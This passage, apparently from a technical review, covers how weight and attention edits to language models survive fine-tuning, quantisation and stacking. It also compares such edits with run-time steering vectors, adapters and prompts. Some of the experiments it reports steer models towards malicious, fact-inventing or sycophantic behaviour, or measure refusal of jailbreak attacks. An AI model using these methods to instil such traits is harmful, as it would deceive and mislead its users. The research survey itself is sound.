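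No published test seems to follow a prompt-free attention edit over a long conversation and separate the effect of the edited cache entries from that of the text. The closest evidence on drift comes from fine-tuned models in general. *Point of Order* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted, all playing particular speakers in long simulated civic debates. Between early and late turns, how recognisable the speakers were changed by an average of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning. The change was smaller with fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons. The fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable over time, possibly because the growing transcript increasingly resembled the training data. That is an advantage in this task, but the same process could make the effect of another edit too strong.

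Such a test would also need an unedited model for comparison. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed Qwen 3 32B through 100 conversations on each of several topics, with GPT-5 playing the user. Even without steering, the model drifted from its normal assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in those about coding and writing.

Vitenko's replay method would work well for a weight edit. A researcher could run the edited model on the same conversation twice, first with its own cache entries and then with the original model's. Activated LoRA already uses the original model's entries, and it sometimes needs a higher rank than an ordinary adapter. Removing edited entries to prevent drift could therefore also weaken the intended behaviour.

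## Does the edit survive later changes to the model?

After merging an edit into a model, people may fine-tune the model for another task, store its weights in fewer bits, or add more edits. Most of the evidence on how these changes affect the original edit comes from studies that wrote facts into feed-forward matrices. Attention edits follow the same algebra, but researchers have tested them far less.

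### Further fine-tuning

If further training adds D to an edited matrix, the matrix then computes xW + λ(xA)B + xD. The edit's term is still there, but it can lose its effect if D cancels it, if changes to earlier layers alter its inputs, or if later layers change how they respond to its output.

Whether D cancels the edit depends on the training data. With plain gradient descent, D is a sum of column-times-row products, one for each training token, where the column is that token's input to the matrix. D has no effect on an input orthogonal to all of these columns, so an edit that responds only to a rare name may survive. An edit to the model's tone contributes at nearly every token, so training on data with a different tone will push against it. LoRA fine-tuning is less selective because its input factor starts with random entries and therefore also responds to inputs that never occurred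 in training.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to write new facts into several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated commonsense questions. Both methods calculate changes to feed-forward matrices, but AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. The table shows the percentage success rate for 1,000 edits.

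| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

LoRA lowered the success rate in every row. Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost intact but erased most of Llama 2's, so the number of retrained weights doesn't predict the damage. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because fine-tuning can alter those little-used directions without raising the fine-tuning loss.

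Freezing the edited weights does not protect an edit. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the unedited layers of Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate on another dataset still fell from 100 to 60.3 per cent. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8 per cent. They also report 90.6 per cent after fine-tuning all the layers, but their main results for the same model, method and number of edits are 49 to 57 per cent, which makes the comparison with fine-tuning all the layers doubtful.

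Edits with common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while those with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", tended to disappear. The edits that survived had also shifted the model's activations more. Erasing an edit did not always restore the original answer. In one case, an edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and the fine-tuned model answered "London". Facts from the original training are more robust than edited ones. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), editing GPT-2 XL reduced its retention of the original facts to about 80 per cent, but later fine-tuning did not reduce it further. The edited facts had a lower retention rate.

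None of these experiments edited attention weights or a general behaviour. An operator who has kept the edit in a separate file can also avoid the problem by fine-tuning the original model and adding the edit afterwards. This works only if the edit still suits the changed model. In one study, personality adapters trained for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B still worked on a blend of weights only a quarter of the way from the base model to the chat version.

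### Rounding

Quantisation stores each weight as one of a limited set of values, which saves memory. In BF16, the 16-bit format of many released models, the available values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.5 therefore has no effect, because the software rounds the result back to 1.5, while adding 0.005 moves the weight to 1.5078. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the gap in this range is 0.125, so an edit has to add more than 0.0625 to change the weight.

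Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained a rank-32 adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, to reduce its mistakes in long programming tasks. The adapter's median change to a weight was only 1.5 per cent of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. They merged the adapter into two released versions of the model and compared the size (norm) of the edit before and after rounding.

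| Edited matrices | Storage format | Share of the edit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | BF16 | 66% |
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | FP8 | 88% |
| Feed-forward (shared experts) | BF16 | 63% |
| Feed-forward (shared experts) | NVFP4, a 4-bit format | 100% |

After rounding to BF16, the edit changed only 2.6 per cent of the weights, but it moved each of those by a whole step, so a third of its norm remained. The rounded edit had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the trained one. It is also generally no longer low-rank, because rounding treats each entry separately.

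On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model still scored 69.1 per cent with this adapter merged in BF16, compared with 63.3 without it. Sandha and colleagues had rounded the merged weights at every step of the adapter's training, so that the loss reflected the stored model. They also trained an ordinary adapter on the same data without this rounding. It lost the same share of its norm when merged, but the model scored only 63.5 with it.

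Rounding can weaken the adapter even when it is kept separate. The software can round the base model's output before adding the adapter's contribution, then round the sum. In a smaller model from the same family, this reduced the adapter to 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength.

Larger edits are more likely to survive rounding. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, removing one typical direction from an output matrix, as ThinkEdit does, changes each weight by roughly 1/√4,096, or 1.6 per cent, of its size. That is well above the 0.2 to 0.4 per cent needed to survive rounding in BF16, but below the 3 to 6 per cent needed in a model already stored in FP8.

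Whether an edit survives rounding also depends on whether the base weights already lie on the grid of allowed values. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers and an edit adds 0.1 to many weights. If the weights are whole numbers, they all round back to where they were. If they are spread evenly between whole numbers, a tenth of them round to a value 1 higher than they would have without the edit, so the average change is still 0.1, with some added noise. Editing a high-precision model and quantising it later can therefore preserve an edit that would vanish in an already quantised model. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) tested an already quantised 4-bit model, which scored 75.6 per cent after merging and rounding, statistically indistinguishable from the 74.0 it scored without the adapter.

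One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the edit to changes the quantised format can represent. Some quantised models store a shared offset for each group of weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes how QA-LoRA trains an adapter that shifts every weight in a group equally, so merging changes only the offset.

### Adding two edits together

To combine two edits to the same matrix, an operator usually adds their products, giving W + λ₁A₁B₁ + λ₂A₂B₂. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying them is a mistake, because (A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) also contains A₁B₂ and A₂B₁, which are in neither edit. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) also advises against it, because the two adapters' internal representations may not match.

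For a given input, the outputs of the two edits add exactly. Whether the edits interfere depends on which directions they read and write. If edit 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0), then for the input (1, 0) it adds (2, 0) by itself.

| Direction edit 2 reads | Row edit 2 writes | Both edits add |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (2, 1.2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−2, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

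In the first row, the reading directions are orthogonal and edit 2 does not respond to this input. In the second, edit 2 responds but writes in an orthogonal direction, so edit 1's contribution is intact. In the last row, the reading and writing directions both overlap, and edit 2 removes more than half of edit 1's effect.

Query-key edits can interfere even without such overlap. If both edits change queries and keys, the logit gains the cross terms Δq₁ · Δk₂ and Δq₂ · Δk₁, which neither edit produces alone. The edits also compete through the softmax. In the three-token example, raising the third logit by 2 increased that token's attention weight from 0.09 to 0.42. If a second edit raises the second token's logit by 2 as well, the third token's weight falls to 0.21.

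Orthogonality within one matrix is also a weak guide to what later layers do with the sum. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), forcing image-generation adapters to be orthogonal gave almost the same image quality as the same method without that constraint.

Results from personality adapters are more encouraging for behaviour. Researchers trained rank-64 adapters to raise or lower each of five traits in Llama 3.1 8B. When they added an adapter that lowers conscientiousness to one that raises extraversion, both traits scored close to their levels with the single adapters, but the effects on the other three were harder to predict. Combining adapters for all five traits did little harm to general knowledge up to a total strength of about 2, but harm was much more likely above that. These results are for whole adapters, so they don't show how edits to attention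 alone combine.

### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank edit can also change which directions dominate a weight matrix. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the largest singular components of weight matrices before and after training in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). LoRA often added large components whose directions had low cosine similarity with every original singular vector. They call these intruder dimensions, and found almost none after full fine-tuning.

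One experiment tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 0.3 of its size lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent and undid a third of the forgetting. Shrinking original components of similar size made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore contributed to forgetting but did little to improve performance on the new task.

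LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after a single task. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the smaller model RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate.

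Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use only the original matrix's singular values to predict how strong an edit has to be before an intruder appears. Their prediction was within a factor of two for 82 per cent of the matrices they examined. Full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold because it spreads its change over hundreds of directions, while LoRA concentrates it in a few. A concentrated edit creates no intruder if it lines up with a direction that already dominates the matrix.

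In one test on a Mistral model, strengthening an adapter only in the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.9 to 9,340. A change of the same total size in the matrices below the threshold raised it to only 39. Low rank is therefore not harmful in itself, and a weak steering edit may create no intruders. But an edit weak enough to avoid forgetting may also be too weak to survive rounding.

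This evidence extends to attention. Xie and Alanwar's adapters covered attention and feed-forward matrices together, and *VeFA* (2025) reported similar numbers of intruders in the query and value matrices of a larger RoBERTa model.

### Thousands of edits

Repeated editing can ruin a model even when each edit is small. Oskin notes that most model editing takes place in feed-forward matrices, and all the long-run evidence here comes from them. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) introduces a method that also edits attention, but this does not settle how thousands of edits would affect attention weights.

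Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the failure to a feedback loop. In the simplest editing method, a rank-one edit changes the matrix's output for an input k from v_old to v_new, and the squared norm of the matrix changes by

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

If the input vector k has length 1 and an edit increases the length of its output from 2 to 3, the squared norm of the weight matrix rises by 5. A larger norm results in longer outputs for later edits, which increase the norm further. In the experiments, the norm grew roughly exponentially. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits and AlphaEdit after about 4,000, and scores on general language tests fell to near zero. Rescaling each new output to a fixed length delayed collapse to about 1,500 edits for MEMIT and beyond 21,000 for AlphaEdit.

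Growth in the norm probably explains only part of the loss of ability. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to damage in the dominant singular directions, which is similar to the effect of intruder dimensions.

Another remedy is to recalculate the total edit each time, so that the result is the same as making all the edits at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove that the norm then stays below a fixed limit. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. (Their proof assumes that the outputs stay bounded, and the feedback loop violates this assumption.) With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3 per cent of 10,000 edits, and it scored 70.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 72.5 after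 the first 1,000. But only 8.8 per cent of its answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same, down from 11.3.

Growing query or key matrices would also scale up the attention logits. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the first token's attention weight from 0.67 to 0.87, so a head could concentrate its attention on a few tokens. This is an inference from the formula. Steering edits would not accumulate like this if an operator replaced the old edit instead of stacking a new one on top.

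### Taking an edit out again

Subtracting a stored edit restores the original weights only if nothing else has changed them. If the model was fine-tuned after the edit, subtraction leaves the original weights plus the changes from fine-tuning, which were learned with the edit in place. Suppose a weight was 1.00, the edit raised it to 1.20, and fine-tuning lowered it to 1.05. Subtracting the edit now gives 0.85, which is below the original value. If fine-tuning had cancelled an edit that made the model friendlier, removing the edit could make the model unfriendly.

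Rounding causes a smaller error. On a grid of whole numbers, a base weight of 2.4 would round to 2, but an edit of 0.2 makes it 2.6, which rounds to 3. Subtracting the edit from the rounded weight gives 2.8, which rounds to 3 instead of 2. If the base weight was already on the grid, subtracting at high precision and rounding again usually recovers it, because the stored weight differs from the exact sum by at most half a step.

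An operator can remove an edit without difficulty after adding others if those were trained or calculated on the original model, since the order of addition doesn't matter. Removal is harder if another edit was calculated from the already edited weights, because that edit depends on the one being removed.

Whether a calculated edit can be undone also depends on what the operator stored. ThinkEdit deletes the component along its length direction v, so restoring it requires either v and the column W_O vᵀ, or a copy of the original matrix. Astra's edit multiplied the component by −5 instead of deleting it, so dividing by −5 would recover it, apart from rounding error.

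## Which steers better, a weight edit or a vector added at run time?

In most direct comparisons, weight edits have changed behaviour more than steering vectors for a similar loss of ability. But the interventions compared usually differ in more than form. A rank-one edit to a matrix that writes into the residual stream adds a fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but its strength varies with the input instead of staying constant. The results therefore depend heavily on which layers and heads the researchers changed and how long they searched for good settings.

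### Turning a steering vector into an edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, come closest to a controlled test, because they use the same steering vectors for both methods. Each attention and feed-forward layer gets its own vector v, the usual difference between average outputs on replies that show a behaviour and on replies that don't. One of their baselines adds these vectors to the outputs of all the layers while the model runs. Steer2Edit instead uses them to work out which parts of the model to change. For an attention head, the calculation has three steps:

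1. Compute the cosine similarity g between the head's average output and v. It is positive if the head usually pushes towards the behaviour and negative if it usually pushes away.
2. Subtract a threshold t from the absolute value of g. If the result is negative, leave the head alone. Otherwise, divide it by a constant s and give it the sign of g. This is the strength λ.
3. Add λkv̂ to the head's output matrix W_O, where v̂ is v scaled to length one and k is the column W_O v̂ᵀ, also scaled to length one.

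With settings in the range used for Llama 2 7B, t is 0.16 and s is 0.04. A head with g = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, a head with g = −0.18 gets −0.5, and a head with g = 0.10 is unchanged. The same rule applies to individual feed-forward units.

ThinkEdit, from the same group, reads and writes along the same directions but always removes the head's component along v. Steer2Edit multiplies that component by 1 + λ/‖W_O v̂ᵀ‖, where λ is the head's strength. If ‖W_O v̂ᵀ‖ is 2, the head with λ = 1 writes 1.5 times as much along v, and the head with λ = −0.5 writes 0.75 times as much. The edit therefore has the most effect on inputs where the head was already writing along v.

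The main test measured how often models refused harmful requests with extra text designed to defeat their safety training. The table gives the percentage each model refused, then its average accuracy on arithmetic, programming and common-sense questions. For steering, it shows the published setting whose accuracy is closest to Steer2Edit's.

| Model | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
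| Llama 2 7B | 49.9 / 35.5 | 70.5 / 27.2 | 88.2 / 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.6 / 51.8 | 79.4 / 37.9 | 97.0 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9 / 76.6 | 85.4 / 76.0 | 98.2 / 76.0 |

The steering result for Llama 2 7B comes from inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to selected heads. In each case, the models refused 13 to 18 percentage points more of the attacks with Steer2Edit than with steering. They also distinguished better between harmful and harmless requests. Llama 2 7B wrongly refused about 66 per cent of harmless prompts that merely look risky with either method. At that rate of wrong refusals, it refused 60.5 per cent of the attacks with steering and 88.1 per cent with Steer2Edit.

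The edit still reduced utility, cutting the 70B model's score on school mathematics from 48.3 to 26.9 per cent. A weaker steering vector raised refusal to 78.9 per cent and kept average accuracy at 48.1 per cent, a trade-off some operators would prefer. Steer2Edit might do as well at a lower strength, but the published 70B results include only its best setting.

On TruthfulQA, Steer2Edit raised the share of questions for which Llama 3 8B preferred the true answer from 40.3 to 53.1 per cent, but average accuracy on other tasks fell from 65.8 to 62.7 per cent. When a different language model labelled the replies used to build the steering vector, the edit reached 50.6 per cent with no loss of accuracy, so part of the trade-off depends on the labels. Sun and colleagues report that, at matched utility and averaged over models, the edit outperformed the best steering baseline by 17.2 per cent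 in refusal, 9.8 per cent in truthfulness and 12.2 per cent in shortening a model's reasoning.

Sun and colleagues matched the data but not the tuning. For Steer2Edit, they tried 125 combinations of three settings and then a finer grid, while the baseline that uses the same vectors has only its strength to adjust. That baseline also changes every layer, so its weaker results could come from steering parts of the model unrelated to the behaviour.

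Two variants of the edit help to separate these explanations. The first spreads the change over all the heads and units instead of a selected few. Both models in the safety test then refused almost nothing and lost nearly all their accuracy on other tasks. The second replaces k with the head's average input, which makes the push more nearly constant. With this variant, Llama 2 7B refused as many attacks as before (87.9 per cent), but its accuracy fell from 28.0 to 21.8 per cent. For truthfulness, the second variant lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.7 to 25.3 per cent but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B. Choosing the right components therefore seems essential, and varying the strength of the push with the input often helps.

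Sun and colleagues also varied the attention and feed-forward edits separately. Editing attention heads produced most of the gains in refusal and truthfulness, and the Gemma edit didn't change the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward units mattered most for shortening reasoning. In Qwen3 4B, attention edits affected reasoning length so little that Sun and colleagues left them out of the final search. All the attention edits were to output matrices, so the experiments don't show how query-key edits compare with steering.

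A weight edit does not always steer better than a vector. Sun and colleagues trained rank-1 LoRA adapters only on replies that showed the desired behaviour, and the adapters had almost no effect. Full fine-tuning on the same replies offered roughly the same trade-offs as steering. Rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so the small, one-sided training set is a more likely cause of the adapters' weak effect than their rank.

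### Subtracting oppositely trained models

*Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the idea of treating the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning as a direction. Adding the difference to a model improves its performance on the task, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, trains two copies of a model on opposite behaviours and uses the difference between them:

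W' = W + m(W₊ − W₋).

Here W₊ comes from the copy trained to show the behaviour, W₋ from the copy trained to avoid it, and m sets the strength. Suppose training changes the first copy by T + C and the second by −T + C, where T is specific to the behaviour and C comes from what the two datasets share, such as topics and format. Subtracting cancels C and leaves 2T. Real training changes won't separate this neatly, but steering vectors are made by subtracting activations for the same reason. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, similarly subtract models trained on contrasting writing styles.

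In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a steering vector, Steer2Edit and their own rank-one edit, TFTV. TFTV changes only attention output matrices. Like Steer2Edit, it writes along the steering direction, but it chooses which direction to read from the head outputs differently. It splits the original matrix into singular components and adds up their input directions, weighted by their singular values, with signs chosen so that the average input gives a positive push along the steering direction. For example, if the input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 3 and 1, and the average input is (1, −2), the edit reads along (3, −1). The average input then adds 3 + 2 = 5 times the steering direction, but the input (−1, −1) adds −2 times it, so the edit can push some inputs in the opposite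 direction.

Perin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B malicious ("evil"), prone to inventing facts, or sycophantic. For each method, they kept the setting with the highest trait score among those whose replies scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence. The table shows the trait score out of 100, then the percentage accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering vector | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Contrastive weights |
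|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 77 | 14 / 76 | 27 / 75 | 63 / 76 | 91 / 74 |
| Llama, invention | 17 / 77 | 62 / 73 | 89 / 76 | 99 / 73 | 99 / 36 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 / 77 | 64 / 75 | 81 / 74 | 95 / 75 | 87 / 77 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 / 79 | 9 / 78 | 5 / 54 | 62 / 79 | 66 / 77 |
| Qwen, invention | 11 / 79 | 89 / 72 | 94 / 77 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 64 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 / 79 | 90 / 76 | 50 / 72 | 90 / 77 | 91 / 64 |

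Contrastive weight steering scored higher than the steering vector on every trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, however, its lead was less than a point, and it lowered the mathematics score by 12 points more than the vector did. Methods tend to look better in the papers that introduce them, and here Steer2Edit did worse than the vector on two of the three Qwen traits.

All the methods started from the same filtered replies, but the number of settings tried varied widely: 5 strengths for the vector, 5 for TFTV, 11 for contrastive weight steering and 125 combinations for Steer2Edit. The vector acted at one layer, while TFTV changed between 6 and 17. Contrastive weight steering used rank-32 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and also trained the embeddings and the output layer, so its results are weak evidence about attention in particular.

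Perin and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at a single layer of Llama, adding the vector either at the end of the layer or directly to the output of attention. TFTV still gave the better balance between trait expression and MMLU score. This is the fairest test of an attention edit against a vector at the same place, but MMLU is a poor measure of damage from steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas. For five of them, MMLU scores moved by no more than half a per cent, even at strengths where the replies had stopped making sense.

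The edits also had smaller effects on other kinds of test. Adding the evil edit to Llama raised its trait score from 0 to 63 but lowered its accuracy on a moral judgement test only from 50.1 to 45.7 per cent. The edit may have changed the model's manner more than its judgement.

Perin and colleagues then reversed each method's chosen setting to suppress the same traits in models whose prompts asked for them. TFTV suppressed all six by 8 to 77 points more than the vector did. Contrastive weight steering also suppressed traits strongly, but in one case it reduced Llama's mathematics score to 0.3 per cent. The strengths were not retuned for suppression, so a gentler setting might have avoided that collapse, and a stronger vector might have done better.

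### Adapters, vectors and prompts

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors, rank-64 LoRA adapters and prompts containing examples as ways to raise each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness and conscientiousness). A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1. The table averages the changes over the five traits. Changes in accuracy on MMLU and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, also use a 0-to-1 scale.

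| Model and method | Trait | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompt | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering vector | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | +0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The vector produced the weakest trait and lowered MMLU scores the most. Handa and colleagues conclude that LoRA gives the strongest personality but reduces ability, while prompting reduces it little. Their results support this difference in ability only for GAIA on Gemma. LoRA and prompting lowered Gemma's MMLU scores by the same amount on average, and on Llama, LoRA scored slightly higher than prompting on both tests.

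This comparison is less well matched than the one in *Steer2Edit*. The vectors came from examples of both high and low levels of each trait, while the adapters and prompts used only the high ones. The adapters also covered feed-forward layers as well as attention. Handa and colleagues calibrated the vectors' strength, but steering towards agreeableness lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.45, which suggests the strength was far too high for the model. They report no steering results for Llama.

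A well-trained vector can come much closer to LoRA. *AxBench* (2025), a common benchmark for steering methods, uses a language model to write training and test examples for 500 concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter and a "shift adapter", which adds learned vectors to the activations, for each concept on Gemma 2 2B. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, LoRA scored 0.914 and the vectors 0.867. LoRA's lead of 0.047 was small but consistent, with an uncertainty range of 0.021 to 0.072. The same judge scored both methods on the same kind of held-out instructions, but the vectors were tuned over six learning rates and LoRA over four. This is the best evidence here that much of a vector's usual disadvantage comes from how it is calculated.

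The standard AxBench baselines are harder to compare because, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), LoRA trains only on examples that contain the concept, while the difference-of-averages vector uses examples with and without it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* notes that, for concepts from mathematics, the training instructions come from sets of mathematics problems, but the test instructions are general requests. This mismatch may put every trained method at a disadvantage against prompting.

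Scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, the test of shift adapters used 64-token replies, while the benchmark's leaderboard uses 128-token replies. Prompting is also competitive with both weight edits and run-time vectors. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompts averaging 93 tokens gave Gemma 2 9B an AxBench score of 1.08, and *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) notes that prompting or fine-tuning often beats steering directions.

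### Steering three heads

Izawa and colleagues improved run-time steering by changing where it acts. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they traced six personas, including malicious, humorous and passionate ones, to the same three heads in one attention layer of each model. They identified the layer as the point where the persona's direction in the residual stream changes sharply and then stays stable, and picked out the heads by measuring how much each contributes to the persona vector at that layer's output. Switching off these heads made prompted personas much weaker, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

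They then compared steering these three heads with steering the whole attention output and with steering the residual stream after the attention or feed-forward layer. They scored each method by the average trait score it can reach while coherence stays above 80 out of 100, which takes its whole range of steering strengths into account. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For making Qwen humorous, it scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the whole attention output and 17.8 for the residual stream after the feed-forward layer.

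All three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait. For inventing facts, steering the residual stream after attention scored 56.3, while steering the three heads scored 38.5. In a larger Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so searching for three heads in one layer may not be enough.

No weight edit took part in these tests, but they suggest a reason for the success of Steer2Edit. Adding a constant to the output of each of three heads shifts the layer's output by

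α(f₁W_O,1 + f₂W_O,2 + f₃W_O,3),

where f is the vector for a head and W_O is that head's output matrix. This sum is itself one fixed vector. Steering the whole attention output also adds a fixed vector at that point, but its vector includes contributions from all the other heads. Leaving these out more than doubled the score for humour, with no change in how the intervention varies between tokens. A large part of Steer2Edit's advantage over its baselines could likewise come from selecting components, which a run-time method can do too.

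### Storing an adaptive vector in the weights

The varying strength of a weight edit is also open to run-time steering, which can calculate a different vector for each token. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, show when such a calculation can go into the weights instead. They train a probe, a formula that estimates from an activation x whether a concept is present. The probe's score is quadratic:

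f(x) = x W_p xᵀ + w · x + b.

To strengthen the concept, the method moves x in the direction that raises this score fastest, which gives x + α(2xW_p + w). In one dimension, if the score is 4x − x², the added amount is α(4 − 2x). An activation of 0 moves up by 4α and an activation of 3 moves down by 2α, so both move towards 2, where the score is highest, whereas a constant vector would push both in the same direction.

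The new activation is a linear function of x plus a constant, so if a matrix W produced x, replacing W with W + 2αWW_p and adding αw to the layer's bias has exactly the same effect as adding the vector at run time. In Zhu and Khalili's construction, a rank-1 probe gives W_p a rank of at most 2, so the weight edit is also low-rank. They prove that no smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic one allows such an exact replacement.

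The method was tested on Llama 2 7B with TruthfulQA by intervening on one attention head. All the methods compared acted at the same place and had the same search budget. The comparison also included a "frozen" version, which keeps the trained probe but replaces its varying vector with the average one.

| Method | True answers | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 41.6% | 20.4% |
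| Quadratic probe, frozen | 38.6% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Difference of averages | 39.5% | 18.8% |

The frozen version performed about as well as a linear probe, so the quadratic probe's advantage came from adapting to the input. This is a cleaner test of whether adapting helps than any in *Steer2Edit*, because the average push was the same in both versions. But the gain over a plain difference of averages was only about two points, and the adaptive version predicted ordinary text worse, with a loss of 2.41 compared with 2.17.

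In another test on the same model, the adaptive edit and the difference of averages both made it refuse harmful requests. One of three kinds of attack succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time with the adaptive edit and 7.8 per cent with the difference of averages. The methods differed by at most a point on the other two. Spherical steering, which rotates activations at run time, reduced the success rate of one attack to zero, compared with 9 per cent for the adaptive edit, but lowered the school mathematics score by about three points. Fixed weights can't reproduce the rotation exactly because it depends on the activation in a nonlinear way. They also can't reproduce an adaptive change to the whole residual stream, because part of that stream bypasses the matrices in each layer.

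### Choosing a method in practice

Both methods require control over the model's weights or the software that runs it, but their practical differences are often larger than their differences in steering quality.

| | Merged weight edit | Separate adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Standard | Must support adapters | Must change activations |
| Switching between users | Needs another copy of the weights | Select another adapter | Select another vector |
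| Adjusting the strength | Rewrite the weights | Rescale the adapter's output | Change α, even between tokens |
| Extra work per token | None | Two thin multiplications per edited matrix | One addition per steered layer |
| Record of the change | Difference from the original weights | Adapter file | Vector and serving code |

Speed is a weak reason to prefer an edit over a single vector. Zhu and Khalili measured Llama 3.1 8B at 2,636.7 tokens per second, both unedited and with an edit absorbed into its weights. Adding a vector at run time reduced this by 0.3 per cent, to 2,629.1, and delayed the first token by a tenth of a millisecond. More elaborate run-time methods can slow the model more, especially if they evaluate a large probe at every token.

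A merged edit is most useful when every user should get the same behaviour, or when the model has to run on other people's machines with standard software. It's a poor fit for a service that offers each customer a different personality, because each merged version needs its own full copy of the weights, while vectors and separate adapters take only kilobytes or megabytes.

Vectors have another advantage when many users share a long prompt. Izawa and colleagues steer only the reply tokens, so the prompt's KV cache is the same for every vector, and a service could compute it once for all users. Each ordinary adapter needs its own cache for the same prompt. Vectors also suit experiments, because changing or removing one takes effect immediately.

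A trained adapter is usually the better choice when the behaviour has to depend on context, or when the examples contain more than a single direction can express. Handa and colleagues' results favour it for personality, provided there is enough training data. Prompting should come first in any such test, since it needs no access to the model's internals and did nearly as well in their experiments.

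Applying several behaviours to the same reply is harder than applying different ones for different users. Perin and colleagues combined three TFTV edits to Llama that suppress maliciousness, hallucination and sycophancy. The unedited model scored 77.1 per cent on school mathematics, and the model with the combined edits scored 79.2. It scored 55.0 with the sum of the steering vectors, 32.3 with Steer2Edit and 1.5 with contrastive weight steering. The TFTV edits kept all three traits below 2 out of 100, but coherence in the sycophancy test fell to 61, below the minimum of 70 that Perin and colleagues required when choosing single edits.

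A weight edit is easier for an outside auditor to examine than a run-time vector. Anyone with the original model can subtract its weights from the edited ones and see exactly which matrices changed. *Watch the Weights* monitors fine-tuned models by interpreting their weights, which avoids the need for data that resembles their unknown training data. A run-time vector leaves the published weights unchanged, so an auditor would have to inspect the serving code and keep a record of which vector acted on which reply.

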